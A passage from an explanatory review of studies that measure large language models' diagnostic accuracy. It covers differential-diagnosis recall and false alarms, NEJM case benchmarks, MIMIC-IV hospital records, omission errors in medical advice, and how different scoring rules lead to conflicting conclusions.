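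The limit on length is essential, because a list of every dangerous cause of chest pain would have perfect recall but be of little use. Models have differed widely in how many diagnoses they list. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024) gave 75 published hospital cases to two older models. GPT-3.5 listed 30 diagnoses per case on average, GPT-4 about 15, and the doctors who had discussed the cases about 17. GPT-4 had the correct diagnosis among its first three in 42% of cases and GPT-3.5, despite its longer lists, in 24%, though this difference could be chance.

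Doctors must also decide which diseases go in the set. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* recommends a scoring key for each case that names the acceptable alternatives and the dangerous mimics (diseases that could be mistaken for a milder one). The key should reflect only what was known at that point. A dangerous disease that later tests ruled out would still count, since leaving it out was risky before those tests.

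*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) uses a stricter rule. Each model gives four alternative diagnoses, and graders may call the list complete only if it includes every must-not-miss disease. This prevents a model from compensating for a missed emergency with several sensible minor diagnoses. However, a list that omits one must-not-miss disease can get the same grade as a list that omits two, and a list of four could never get the top grade in a case with five such diseases.

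Another option is to weight diseases by severity. Zhou's team gives each disease in the reference differential one weight for severity and another for how strongly it belongs there. The omission score is the omitted share of the total weight, so leaving out a heart attack raises the score more than leaving out reflux. The score depends on how the severity weights are chosen.

### What a long list costs

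At a threshold of 2%, doctors investigate 49 patients without an embolism for each one who has it. The formula already includes that harm, but only for one disease at a time. If a patient's list includes five dangerous diseases at 2% each, and the patient can have at most one of them, there is a 90% chance that all five investigations are needless. Scans also turn up harmless abnormalities that lead to more tests. And if most warnings are false, doctors may start ignoring the correct ones too.

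In *DynamicDx* (2026), a test of diagnosis from videos of patients, two raters judged lists of ten tests for 71 clips without knowing where each list came from. They counted 3.4 to 3.6 unnecessary tests in the model's list, compared with 2.6 to 3.1 in fixed checklists and 5.8 to 7.7 in a random selection. Leaving out a needed test can also do harm. Across all 355 lists, diagnoses were right 58% of the time when the list included a decisive test and 14% when it didn't.

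Some recent models still achieve high recall by listing more diagnoses. In *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a comparison of ten models on artificial patient records, the models with high recall listed too many diagnoses and were less precise. Studies that report recall therefore also need to report the length of the list and some measure of false alarms.

### Eighteen cases at triage

Brodeur and colleagues measured o1-preview's coverage of "cannot-miss" diagnoses at triage on teaching cases from NEJM Healer, a set of virtual patients. The target diagnoses came from an earlier study, in which three attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) in internal medicine had verified them. Two of the 20 cases had no cannot-miss diagnoses, which left 18.

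The median share that o1-preview included was 0.92, and the middle half of its results ranged from 0.62 to 1.0. This was not significantly higher than the shares for GPT-4, attending physicians or residents (doctors still in specialist training). The comparison involved only 70 lists, with 18 each from o1-preview, GPT-4 and the attending physicians, and 16 from residents.

On the same 20 cases, o1-preview got a perfect score for documenting its reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for the attending physicians. Despite this large lead, it did not demonstrably cover more of the dangerous diseases. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this among the study's limitations and call these diagnoses "crucial".

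The experiment shows that o1-preview often left out dangerous diseases. In about a quarter of the cases, it included no more than 62% of them. But 18 cases can't show that the model and the doctors were equally good. The interquartile range suggests a standard deviation of around 28 percentage points, so a comparison of two independent groups of 18 would reliably detect only a difference of 25 to 30 points. The median was 92%, which left little room for a gain of that size. Eighteen cases are also too few to reveal much about rare failures. A model that missed a dangerous disease in one case in 20 would have a 40% chance of missing none in 18 cases.

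The published score also did not account for false alarms or the length of the list. The researchers capped every differential at five diagnoses in their emergency department experiment, but there they scored closeness to the final diagnosis rather than coverage of dangerous diseases.

A commentary, *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), argues more broadly from this result that language models learn to continue a text and to please their users, and that no stage of training makes them represent how much worse some errors are than others. That may be true, but this experiment is poor evidence for it, because attending physicians know how dangerous it is to miss a heart attack, and they didn't score significantly higher than o1-preview.

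### Dangerous diseases in hospital records

*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and newer study that used MIMIC-IV records of emergency patients admitted to hospital. The models and one clinician named each patient's diagnoses from what was on record at admission. The researchers then looked separately at six diseases in which delay is dangerous: heart attack, sepsis, bleeding in the skull, pulmonary embolism, stroke and bleeding in the gut. Recall is the share of recorded cases that were named, and precision is the share of warnings that matched a recorded case.

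| | Recall, six diseases | Precision, six diseases | Diagnoses per patient, all diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 78% | 44% | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 25–28% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 25–28% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on these records | 54% | 78% | 1.2 |

Claude missed the fewest dangerous diseases but flagged them most often. In a sample of 200 patients, it named at least one of the six dangerous diseases for 46 patients, while the records of 14 patients listed one. The small Qwen model had the best overall score when the researchers counted every diagnosis equally, but it missed almost half of the dangerous ones.

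The precision figures understate how well the models and the clinician did, because the reference diagnoses are the ones the hospital billed for. If a doctor rightly suspected an embolism and a scan ruled it out, the suspicion counts as a false alarm. Training on such records also teaches a model to leave out dangerous diseases that nobody has confirmed yet. When Li and colleagues counted only dangerous diagnoses with direct evidence in the record at admission, the Qwen model's recall rose to 85%, the highest of any system. The clinician and two of the models were tested on only part of the test set, so small differences between them mean little.

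Li's team also compared the systems at equal list lengths, counting all diagnoses with direct evidence rather than only the six dangerous ones. With five entries allowed, recall was 81% for Claude, 77% for GPT-5.5 and 54% for Qwen. With one entry, Qwen reached 51%, while recall fell by 16 to 20 percentage points for the leading general models because many of their correct answers were lower in the list. It is still unknown how many of the dangerous diseases would stay on such a short list, and developers have since released stronger models.

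Naming the right disease and recognising an emergency are also different abilities. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested two triage tools for patients, PLT and rPLT, on four cases each of stroke, embolism and heart attack, running every case 20 times. PLT named embolism as the main diagnosis in 44 of 80 runs and rPLT in 21, but each tool's usual urgency rating matched the reference in only one of the four embolism cases. Both tools named stroke more often, PLT in 63 runs and rPLT in 47, and rPLT rated the urgency of all four stroke cases correctly. These counts cover only the main diagnosis, so they don't show whether embolism appeared further down. Some of rPLT's failures were broad labels that weren't necessarily wrong.

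### Omissions in medical advice

Leaving a disease off the list does harm mainly because nobody then orders the test or treatment for it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured omissions at that later step, in advice about what to do for a patient. Its benchmark, NOHARM, doesn't score differentials. A model could name embolism but not recommend the scan, or recommend the right blood test without naming the disease it detects.

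The cases come from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. For the latest version, from 2026, the researchers selected 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details to hide the patients' identities. For each case, specialists approved ten alterations that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. The 100 original cases and 1,000 variants make 1,100 tasks.

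To build the scoring key, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad actions in each case. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 options, including tests, drugs, referrals and advice to the patient. Three board-certified physicians rated every option from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated its potential harm as severe. A grading program built on language models compared each answer with the key and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

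Twenty language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates, and every system did worse on the altered cases. Asking for complete answers made the clinical tools worse but improved the general models, so some of the general models' omissions were easy to avoid.

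The 24.6% rate is for the worst system and doesn't mean that a quarter of patients would come to harm. It assumes that a doctor follows the advice exactly and adds nothing. The grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The patients were mostly outpatients with puzzling but not urgent problems, so the rates may not apply to an emergency department. The overall score weights mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose those weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, so the weights aren't estimates of B and C.

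The researchers also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians in the US. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available in a chat window and two with any resource they liked. The order varied between physicians, and the researchers scored all 606 plans with the same key. On average, plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI, but the gain was modest and the physicians still scored below leading models working alone.

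Some physicians didn't use the AI when they could. Those who did scored considerably higher, but the comparison wasn't randomised, and they may have been more skilled or had easier cases. In the 222 cases where a physician consulted the supplied GPT-5.4, they sent it an average of only 1.8 messages and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone, because the physicians had also thought of useful actions that the model missed.

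## How accurate are the models on written cases?

Researchers have used the NEJM's clinicopathological conference (CPC) cases to judge diagnostic programs since the late 1950s. Each case opens with a written account of a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital. An expert who usually had no part in the patient's care then works towards a diagnosis, and the case ends with the confirmed diagnosis. To test a model, researchers give it only the opening account and check whether its list of possible diagnoses includes the confirmed one.

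### From GPT-4 to o3

In 2023, Zahir Kanjee, Byron Crowe and Adam Rodman tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 70 written cases. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 64% of them and ranked it first in 39%. Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues used 75 cases and found that GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis in a similar share, 68%, compared with 48% for the older GPT-3.5. However, they pooled each model's answers from four attempts, which gave it more chances to be right.

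Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, on 143 cases. Its lists included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases, or 97.9% if close and helpful entries count.

The fairest comparison between the two models uses the 70 cases from 2023. O1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of them and GPT-4 in 72.9%. The models scored the same on 48 cases, while o1-preview did better on 17 and GPT-4 on five. GPT-4's result is higher than its original 64% only because this comparison also counts very close answers.

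*Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) extended the record to 377 cases from 2015 to February 2025 and to newer models, including OpenAI's o3.

| Model | First published | Cases | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 70 | 39% | 64% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 143 | 52% | 78.3% |
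| o3 | 2025 | 377 | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 377 | – | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 377 | – | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2025 | 377 | – | 58% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the studies used different cases and graders. Two physicians graded o1-preview's lists. Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the lists in Buckley's study. When tested on lists that physicians had already graded, GPT-4.1 agreed with them on 86%.

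In the study by McDuff and colleagues, 20 internists who could search the internet freely put the correct diagnosis first in 24% of 302 such cases and in their top ten in 45%. O3's lead over them is far too large for differences in grading to explain. But the internists were generalists, and CPC cases come from every specialty.

Buckley's team also built CaBot, a version of o3 that searches the medical literature and writes a full discussion in the style of the NEJM's experts. Physicians compared its text with the published expert's in 62 blind trials and identified the source correctly in only 16. They also rated CaBot's text higher. These results are evidence that CaBot writes convincingly, but a discussion can be convincing even when its diagnosis is wrong.

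### Could the models have memorised the answers?

O1-preview's training data ended in October 2023, so it could have included most of the 143 cases and their answers. Brodeur and colleagues therefore compared its accuracy on cases from before and after that date. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

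The percentages imply 109 earlier cases and only 34 later ones. With so few later cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 23 points in favour of the earlier cases to about 10 points in favour of the later ones. If o1-preview had only been reproducing memorised answers, it would have been far less accurate on the later cases, and it wasn't. The comparison can't rule out a smaller benefit from memorisation.

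In their preprint, Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1-preview on six "landmark" cases from the set that Berner's team used to test four diagnostic programs in 1994. Nobody has released these cases publicly, so that they stay usable as a test. For each case, o1-preview had to name three possible diagnoses, give the findings for and against each, choose one and propose up to three next steps. Graders scored every part.

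O1-preview's median score was 97%. In an earlier study with the same cases, GPT-4 had scored 92%, physicians with access to GPT-4 76% and physicians with their usual resources 74%. None of o1-preview's leads was statistically significant. Its estimated advantage over the physicians without AI was 20.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9. An interval this wide is expected with six cases and one answer to each. Answers also earn points for reasoning that is written out in full, so a doctor who knows why a disease is unlikely but doesn't write it down may score lower. The landmark cases are good evidence that o1-preview can do well on cases it hasn't seen, but they don't establish whether it is better than a doctor.

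A later version of Buckley's paper adds a harder test, using letters that a model is unlikely to have seen. Doctors write these letters to summarise a patient's case when applying to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for patients with unexplained illnesses. CaBot, now running on GPT-5.4, read 72 of the letters and named the specific diagnosis or gene in 46 (64%). For most of the 72 patients, however, the reference answer was only the network's best suggestion from the records. CaBot was right for 13 (50%) of the 26 patients whom the network had evaluated and diagnosed.

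### The Mass General Brigham study

On 13 April 2026, two weeks before the *Science* article appeared, a team from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham published *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), which appears to show the opposite result. The team tested 21 models during 2025. The oldest included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and the newest GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The team also included OpenAI's o1, so the disagreement can't come simply from one team using older models.

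The test used 29 vignettes from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work, which reveal the patient's case in stages. The model first answers questions about the differential diagnosis, then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. It receives the next batch of information even if its earlier answers were wrong. Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reported that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time and failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The paper makes a slightly weaker claim, describing the failure rate for differentials as "often exceeding 0.80".

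Those failures depend on a strict rule. The vignettes require the reader to select all the answers that apply. Rao, Pang and colleagues, who first used these vignettes in *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (2023), explained that the task in a differential question is to decide which of several conditions one can't yet eliminate. In the 2026 study, a medical student matched the model's free-text answer to the Manual's options, and the answer counted as a failure if it missed any correct option or included any incorrect one.

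Under rules like this, a model can have a high failure rate even when its answers are fairly good. If a question has eight options and the model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all eight right on 17% of questions (0.8⁸) and is scored as failing the other 83%.

The rule may also explain a discrepancy in the figures for final diagnoses. HealthDay (2026) reported failure rates below 40%, an oddly high limit for models that are right more than 90% of the time. The two figures fit together if only the 90% includes partial credit.

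### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues also introduced a summary measure, the Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs, or PrIME-LLM. It combines a model's accuracy on five kinds of question: differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous. Picture five axes spreading from a centre at equal angles, with the model's accuracy marked on each and the marks joined into a pentagon. The score is the area of that pentagon divided by the area for a model with 100% on every axis. If *a*₁ to *a*₅ are the accuracies in order around the pentagon, this works out as:

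PrIME-LLM = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5

A model with 80% on every axis scores 0.64. The score is meant to penalise uneven performance. Marc Succi, the study's corresponding author, told TechTarget that an average "can hide a model that performs very badly in one of those domains".

The pentagon only partly achieves this, because its area depends on the order of the axes. A model with 50% on two axes and 100% on the other three also averages 80%. It scores 0.65, slightly above the balanced model, if the two weak axes are adjacent, and 0.60, below the balanced model, if they are not.

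PrIME-LLM ranked the 21 models in almost the same order as plain accuracy did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The researchers stress that its scores are more spread out, from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, while plain accuracy ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90. But multiplying accuracies together widens the range by itself. For example, squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81.

The formula is more useful for checking what the 80% failure rate means. If Grok 4 had been 20% accurate on differential questions, it could have scored at most 0.68, even with perfect marks on everything else. To reach its score of 0.78, it needed at least 45% accuracy on differential questions. The pentagon must therefore be based on a more lenient measure of accuracy than the failure rate, one that gives partial credit. In the paper's regression, differential questions scored about 21 percentage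 points below final-diagnosis questions. If final diagnoses were a little over 90% right, differentials were probably around 70% right on the lenient measure, even though the same answers counted as failures more than 80% of the time on the stricter one.

### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the conflict comes from differences in scoring. The Bond score that Brodeur and colleagues used deducts nothing for wrong entries if the list includes the patient's disease. O1-preview's top-scoring list for the *Erysipelothrix* patient included six other diseases. The same list would fail under the Mass General Brigham rule if the answer key left out any of those six, such as tick-borne relapsing fever.

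Test selection shows the same pattern. Brodeur and colleagues judged o1-preview's choice of next test correct in 87.5% of 136 CPC cases, and Buckley and colleagues found o3's choice appropriate in 98% of theirs. Under Buckley's rubric, a plan can get full marks even if it includes more tests than the doctors ordered. In the Mass General Brigham study, where an unnecessary test makes the answer incorrect, choosing tests was the models' second-weakest skill.

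The two sources also differ in when the model has to answer. The CPC accounts usually give a long series of test results first, while the Manual's differential questions come before the tests. Buckley's team split each CPC account into events, such as the months at home before admission, and asked for a new list after each one. o3 listed the correct diagnosis in only 27% of cases after the first event, but this had risen by 29 percentage points by the fifth. So even a lenient score is much lower when the model knows little about the patient. The gap in the *MSD* vignettes also remains when models get partial credit. In the 2023 study, which gave a point for every correct decision, ChatGPT scored 60.3% on differentials and 76.9% on final diagnoses.

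The settings may have lowered some models' scores. Rao's team tested the base models with web search and optional reasoning modes off. They didn't repeat the test with these features on, so the study doesn't show how much difference they would have made. Models built for reasoning had an average PrIME-LLM score of 0.76, against 0.67 for the others, but they also tended to be newer. O1, which always reasons before it answers, also did significantly better on final diagnoses than on choosing tests.

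In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), Susana Manso García, a Spanish general practitioner, listed among the study's limitations that the vignettes are on the internet with their solutions. Having seen the solutions should have raised a model's score, so memorised answers can't explain the failures. She also pointed out that medical students graded the answers, which introduces some subjectivity, and only one student graded each response.

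The two teams reached different conclusions. Rao and colleagues wrote that doctors preserve uncertainty and refine their list, "whereas LLMs collapse prematurely onto single answers". They would limit the models to supervised work on cases with little uncertainty. Brodeur and colleagues concluded that language models "have now eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning" and that trials with real patients are urgently needed. In their preprint, they had called the performance "superhuman", but that word is not in the title or abstract of the *Science* article.

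The published scores don't establish premature collapse, in which models settle on an answer too early, because the scoring rule fails a list with one disease too many as well as a list with one too few. Doctors might also fail most of the questions under this rule, but none took the test, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't design it to compare models with people.

However, Rao's team measured whether the whole list is right, which the CPC scores don't measure. A doctor who uses the list to decide what to rule out needs the other entries to be sensible too. Splitting the failures into omissions and extras would help, because leaving out meningitis is a very different mistake from adding an unlikely virus.

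### Scores from late 2026

The CPC scores in the table are for models from 2023 to 2025. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for newer models on 333 cases that clinicians wrote for the benchmark. The model questions a simulated patient, orders tests and then records a single diagnosis. A case counts as fully solved only if the model gives the correct diagnosis, uses every required tool (to order a test, for example), respects any limits on its actions and asks about every essential topic.

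| Model | Correct diagnosis | Fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 24.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 83.2% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 66.4% | 3.9% |

This study could be reported as showing either 91% accuracy or 71% failure. The strict score again combines serious and trivial faults. The median case requires five tools and four topics, and a topic doesn't count if the patient brings it up before the model asks. Claude Opus 5 covered 89.9% of the topics on average, but used all the required tools in only 44.1% of cases. Some of those omissions would matter to a patient, because a correct diagnosis without the confirming test is partly a guess.

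The autumn 2026 version of Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* tests a narrower decision, whether a patient needs prompt attention. Each model reads general practitioners' intake summaries for 900 synthetic patients. The scoring penalises a missed serious case seven times as heavily as a false alarm. A perfect model scores 100, and one that flags every patient as a possible heart attack scores 0. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 73.5, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 could be due to chance. The company sells clinical software and had used three of the tested models to write the scoring rules or review the literature behind them, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test.

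### What written cases leave out

CPC cases describe real patients, but they are chosen for teaching and have firm answers. That excludes illnesses nobody ever explained and most cases of ordinary pneumonia, so the pretest probabilities differ from those in practice. One of the cases that o1-preview solved and GPT-4 didn't was anti-MDA-5 dermatomyositis, a rare inflammatory disease of skin and muscle. Such a disease is a reasonable first guess in an NEJM case but would nearly always be wrong in general practice. A model that favours rare diseases because the text reads like a journal case would therefore score higher on this test but perform worse in the clinic. The *MSD* vignettes have the opposite bias, since they describe classic presentations of conditions that doctors commonly see.

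Clinicians have also chosen what information to include in the cases. Buckley and colleagues warn that CPC accounts are highly curated and dense with information, so careless use of them can overstate how well a model would do in real life. They measured part of this effect by deleting normal findings, such as "there was no lymphadenopathy" (swollen lymph nodes). The share of cases with the correct diagnosis in first place fell by about four to five percentage points across models. A doctor has to think of a disease before checking for its signs, so even a normal finding reflects some of the doctor's reasoning.

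The same is true of scans, which usually reach the model as a specialist's description. When Buckley's team gave o3 only the images and tables from 356 cases, it listed the correct diagnosis in 40%. The missing patient history accounts for some of that drop, but o3 was also weak on NEJM picture questions with no accompanying text, choosing the right answer for 55% of the radiology images.

A complete written case also gives the model information it would otherwise have to gather. Fang's team gave some models the patient's full intake information at once and compared their diagnoses with those from the conversation. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 points better in conversation, where it could also order tests. DeepSeek-v4-pro did worse in conversation, falling from about 64% with the written information to 29%. A hospital that chose between these two models using only written cases would miss this difference.

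Finally, the answer key can be wrong. This is less likely in CPC cases, where later investigations confirmed the diagnosis, than in synthetic cases, where somebody has to decide the right answer. After clinical advisers questioned an earlier version of MedSafe-Dx, its developers reviewed the medical literature and judged that about two-thirds of the answers they had penalised were safe. They have since removed the contentious cases, which makes the score more trustworthy but leaves out patients doctors disagree about.

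## How accurate are they on real hospital records?

Nurses and doctors write hospital records in a hurry and for their own use. The text repeats itself, mentions old problems that no longer matter and leaves out what everyone on the ward already knows. To see whether high scores on tidy cases carry over to such records, Brodeur and colleagues tested o1, the full version of o1-preview, on the records of emergency patients from Beth Israel Deaconess. These records are private, so o1 is very unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

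### Seventy-six emergency patients

The researchers randomly selected 80 patients who came to the emergency department during a two-week period and were then admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. The published results cover 76 of them. For each patient, the researchers took text directly from the electronic record at three points: triage, the end of the emergency physician's assessment, and admission to a ward or intensive care.

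Two internists on the research team read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and separately wrote down the final diagnosis. They settled disagreements in person. Two other internists then read the text from each point and listed up to five possible diagnoses. So did o1 and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's reasoning stage.

The two internists who had decided the final diagnoses also graded the lists, so the researchers hid who had written each one. According to the preprint by Brodeur and colleagues, a program extracted the disease names and a language model spelled out abbreviations, which left plain ranked lists. An emergency physician compared 100 of these with the originals and found one error. When asked to guess whether a person or a model had written each list, one internist answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%.

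The table shows how often each list included the correct diagnosis or something very close to it (a Bond score of 4 or 5), with the number of patients in brackets.

| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

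O1 also did better than GPT-4o overall. The differences were significant only at the first two points, and at admission o1 was two patients ahead of the better physician. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for o1's triage score is wide, from about 56% to 77%.

The graders' 54% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.51, which is usually described as moderate (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). They resolved their differences by discussion. Inconsistent grading makes the exact percentages less certain, but because the graders didn't know who had written the lists, it is more likely to have hidden part of a real difference than to have created a false one.

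### What outside doctors made of it

The physicians in the comparison were internists, although several headlines announced that AI had beaten emergency doctors. Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, made this objection in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026), and NPR and TechCrunch later changed their headlines. She pointed out that internists rarely have to diagnose a patient from a triage note, and that o1's lead disappeared at admission, where internists normally take over. Her explanation is plausible, but the admission text also included the ward team's assessment, so the gap may have closed because o1 and the internists both had a colleague's diagnosis to work from. Repeating the comparison with emergency physicians would help separate the two explanations.

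Panthagani mainly criticized the scoring. An emergency doctor limited to five possible causes of chest pain will include rare, deadly ones and may leave out heartburn, which lowers the doctor's score if heartburn turns out to be the cause. Panthagani would rather know how often a model misses a deadly disease, which Brodeur and colleagues measured only on the teaching cases.

The records also contained other clinicians' conclusions, even at triage. Rodman, a senior author of the study, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models are good at integrating information a physician has curated but not at the rest of the diagnostic process, such as examining the patient or phoning other people. The 81.6% at admission therefore partly measures how well the hospital's doctors had already done. Comparing it with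 the accuracy of the treating team's working diagnosis at the same point would make it easier to interpret.

The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that gathers experts' comments for journalists, published several other reactions in *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey stressed that o1 gave second opinions and did not make decisions in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield wanted to know which patients the model failed, for instance whether they were elderly, spoke little English or had unusual symptoms. The study could hardly have answered that, because there were only 25 failures at triage. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a project to build a rival European model, called the evaluation "exemplary" but doubted that results from Boston would hold for an elderly patient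 with a head injury in London.

The sample also excluded patients who went home and those admitted for surgery, and neither the models nor the physicians could see the patients or the scans. Rodman thought o1 would probably have done worse on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. David Reich, chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System in New York, told NPR that the model was "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time", but that nobody yet knew how to fit it into clinical work in a way that improved care.

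Rodman claims only that the study shows the models' diagnostic performance wasn't just a product of tidy vignettes. The experiment supports this well. It is weaker evidence that o1 is better than doctors, because only two doctors took part and they were working outside their usual role.

### How earlier models failed

Two years before the *Science* article, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion using records from the same hospital. The study took 2,400 patients with abdominal pain from the MIMIC-IV database, all of whom had one of four diseases: appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the bowel). Other researchers have since used MIMIC-IV to test Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO and, in *Uncertainty-aware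 large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, to train models that express uncertainty.

At the time, the database's terms of use prohibited sending records to companies such as OpenAI or Google, so Hager's team tested models they could run themselves. These were Meta's Llama 2 and four models derived from it, each with 70 billion parameters. On a sample of 80 patients, with all the information supplied at once, three German residents averaged 87.5% and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. The models' averages were 16 to 25 percentage points below the doctors'. When three of the models had to request the information themselves, their accuracy across all 2,400 patients fell to between 45.5% and 54.9%.

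The models often failed to tell whether a laboratory result was low, normal or high, even though they were given its reference range. A line of ordinary code can do this without error. Llama 2 Chat recognised 26.5% of the low results and 50.1% of the high ones. The best model, OASST, recognised 70.2% and 77.2%.

Accuracy also depended on the order of the information. Changing the order of examination, laboratory results and scans moved Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points, although under Bayes' rule the same findings give the same probabilities in any order. The best order differed between diseases, so a doctor would have needed to know the diagnosis to choose it.

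More information often made the answers worse. Llama 2 Chat was 18.5 points more accurate on cholecystitis when given only the patient's history and radiology reports, and 21.6 points more accurate on pancreatitis when given only the history and laboratory results. Removing all normal laboratory results also generally helped, but this is a poor long-term solution because doctors use normal results to rule diseases out.

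### Newer models on the same patients

Hager's group has since tested current models on these patients' cases. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) used a language model and fixed rules to turn MIMIC's discharge summaries into tables. They then rebuilt the case texts from those tables and repeated the test, giving the models all the information.

| Model | Correct diagnosis, four diseases |
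|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (70 billion parameters, 2023) | 58.8% |
| OASST (70 billion parameters, 2023) | 67.8% |
| Qwen3.5 2B (2 billion parameters) | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 90.4% |

The best of these models are now about as accurate as the doctors in Hager's study, although the doctors saw only 80 of the patients. Even a model small enough to run on a laptop does far better than Llama 2 did. The 2024 paper is still useful as a list of things to test, but its accuracy figures are out of date for current language models.

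The test is also easier than it sounds. In 791 of 957 appendicitis cases, the radiologist's report directly described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. Every patient also had one of the four illnesses.

Doctors more often have to decide whether a patient has appendicitis at all. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) tested this decision on children at two German hospitals. In Regensburg, GPT-5.5 diagnosed 74.8% of 202 children correctly and missed 17 of the 86 who had appendicitis. In Düsseldorf, it diagnosed 70.8% of 301 correctly and missed 78 of the 230 with appendicitis. A hybrid of a language model and conventional machine learning was correct for 85.1% of the children in Regensburg and 80.7% in Düsseldorf, and it missed only two of the Regensburg cases. A model that scores well at telling four diseases apart may therefore still be unsafe for deciding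 which children to send home.

Schwethelm and colleagues also built a broader benchmark from 10,000 admissions with 19 diseases, including pulmonary embolism and heart attack. The models were given the names of the diseases but had to request examinations and tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9%, almost the same as on the four abdominal diseases, and the other larger models scored between 82% and 84%. Qwen3.5 2B, which had done well on the four abdominal diseases, fell to 51.3%.

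*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026) describes MIRA, a system that works inside a simulated hospital record and achieved similar results. It diagnosed more than 500 MIMIC emergency cases while a second AI agent played the patient, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. The Financial Times' *AI medical tools match or surpass doctors for advice* reports that MIRA was 87.1% accurate across eight conditions, compared with 78.1% for a panel of six physicians.

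### Measurements that change over time

Some diseases show up only in a series of test results. A patient who is bleeding into the gut may arrive with a normal level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, because the body has not yet diluted the remaining blood with fluid. The bleeding becomes apparent when the level falls over the next few hours.

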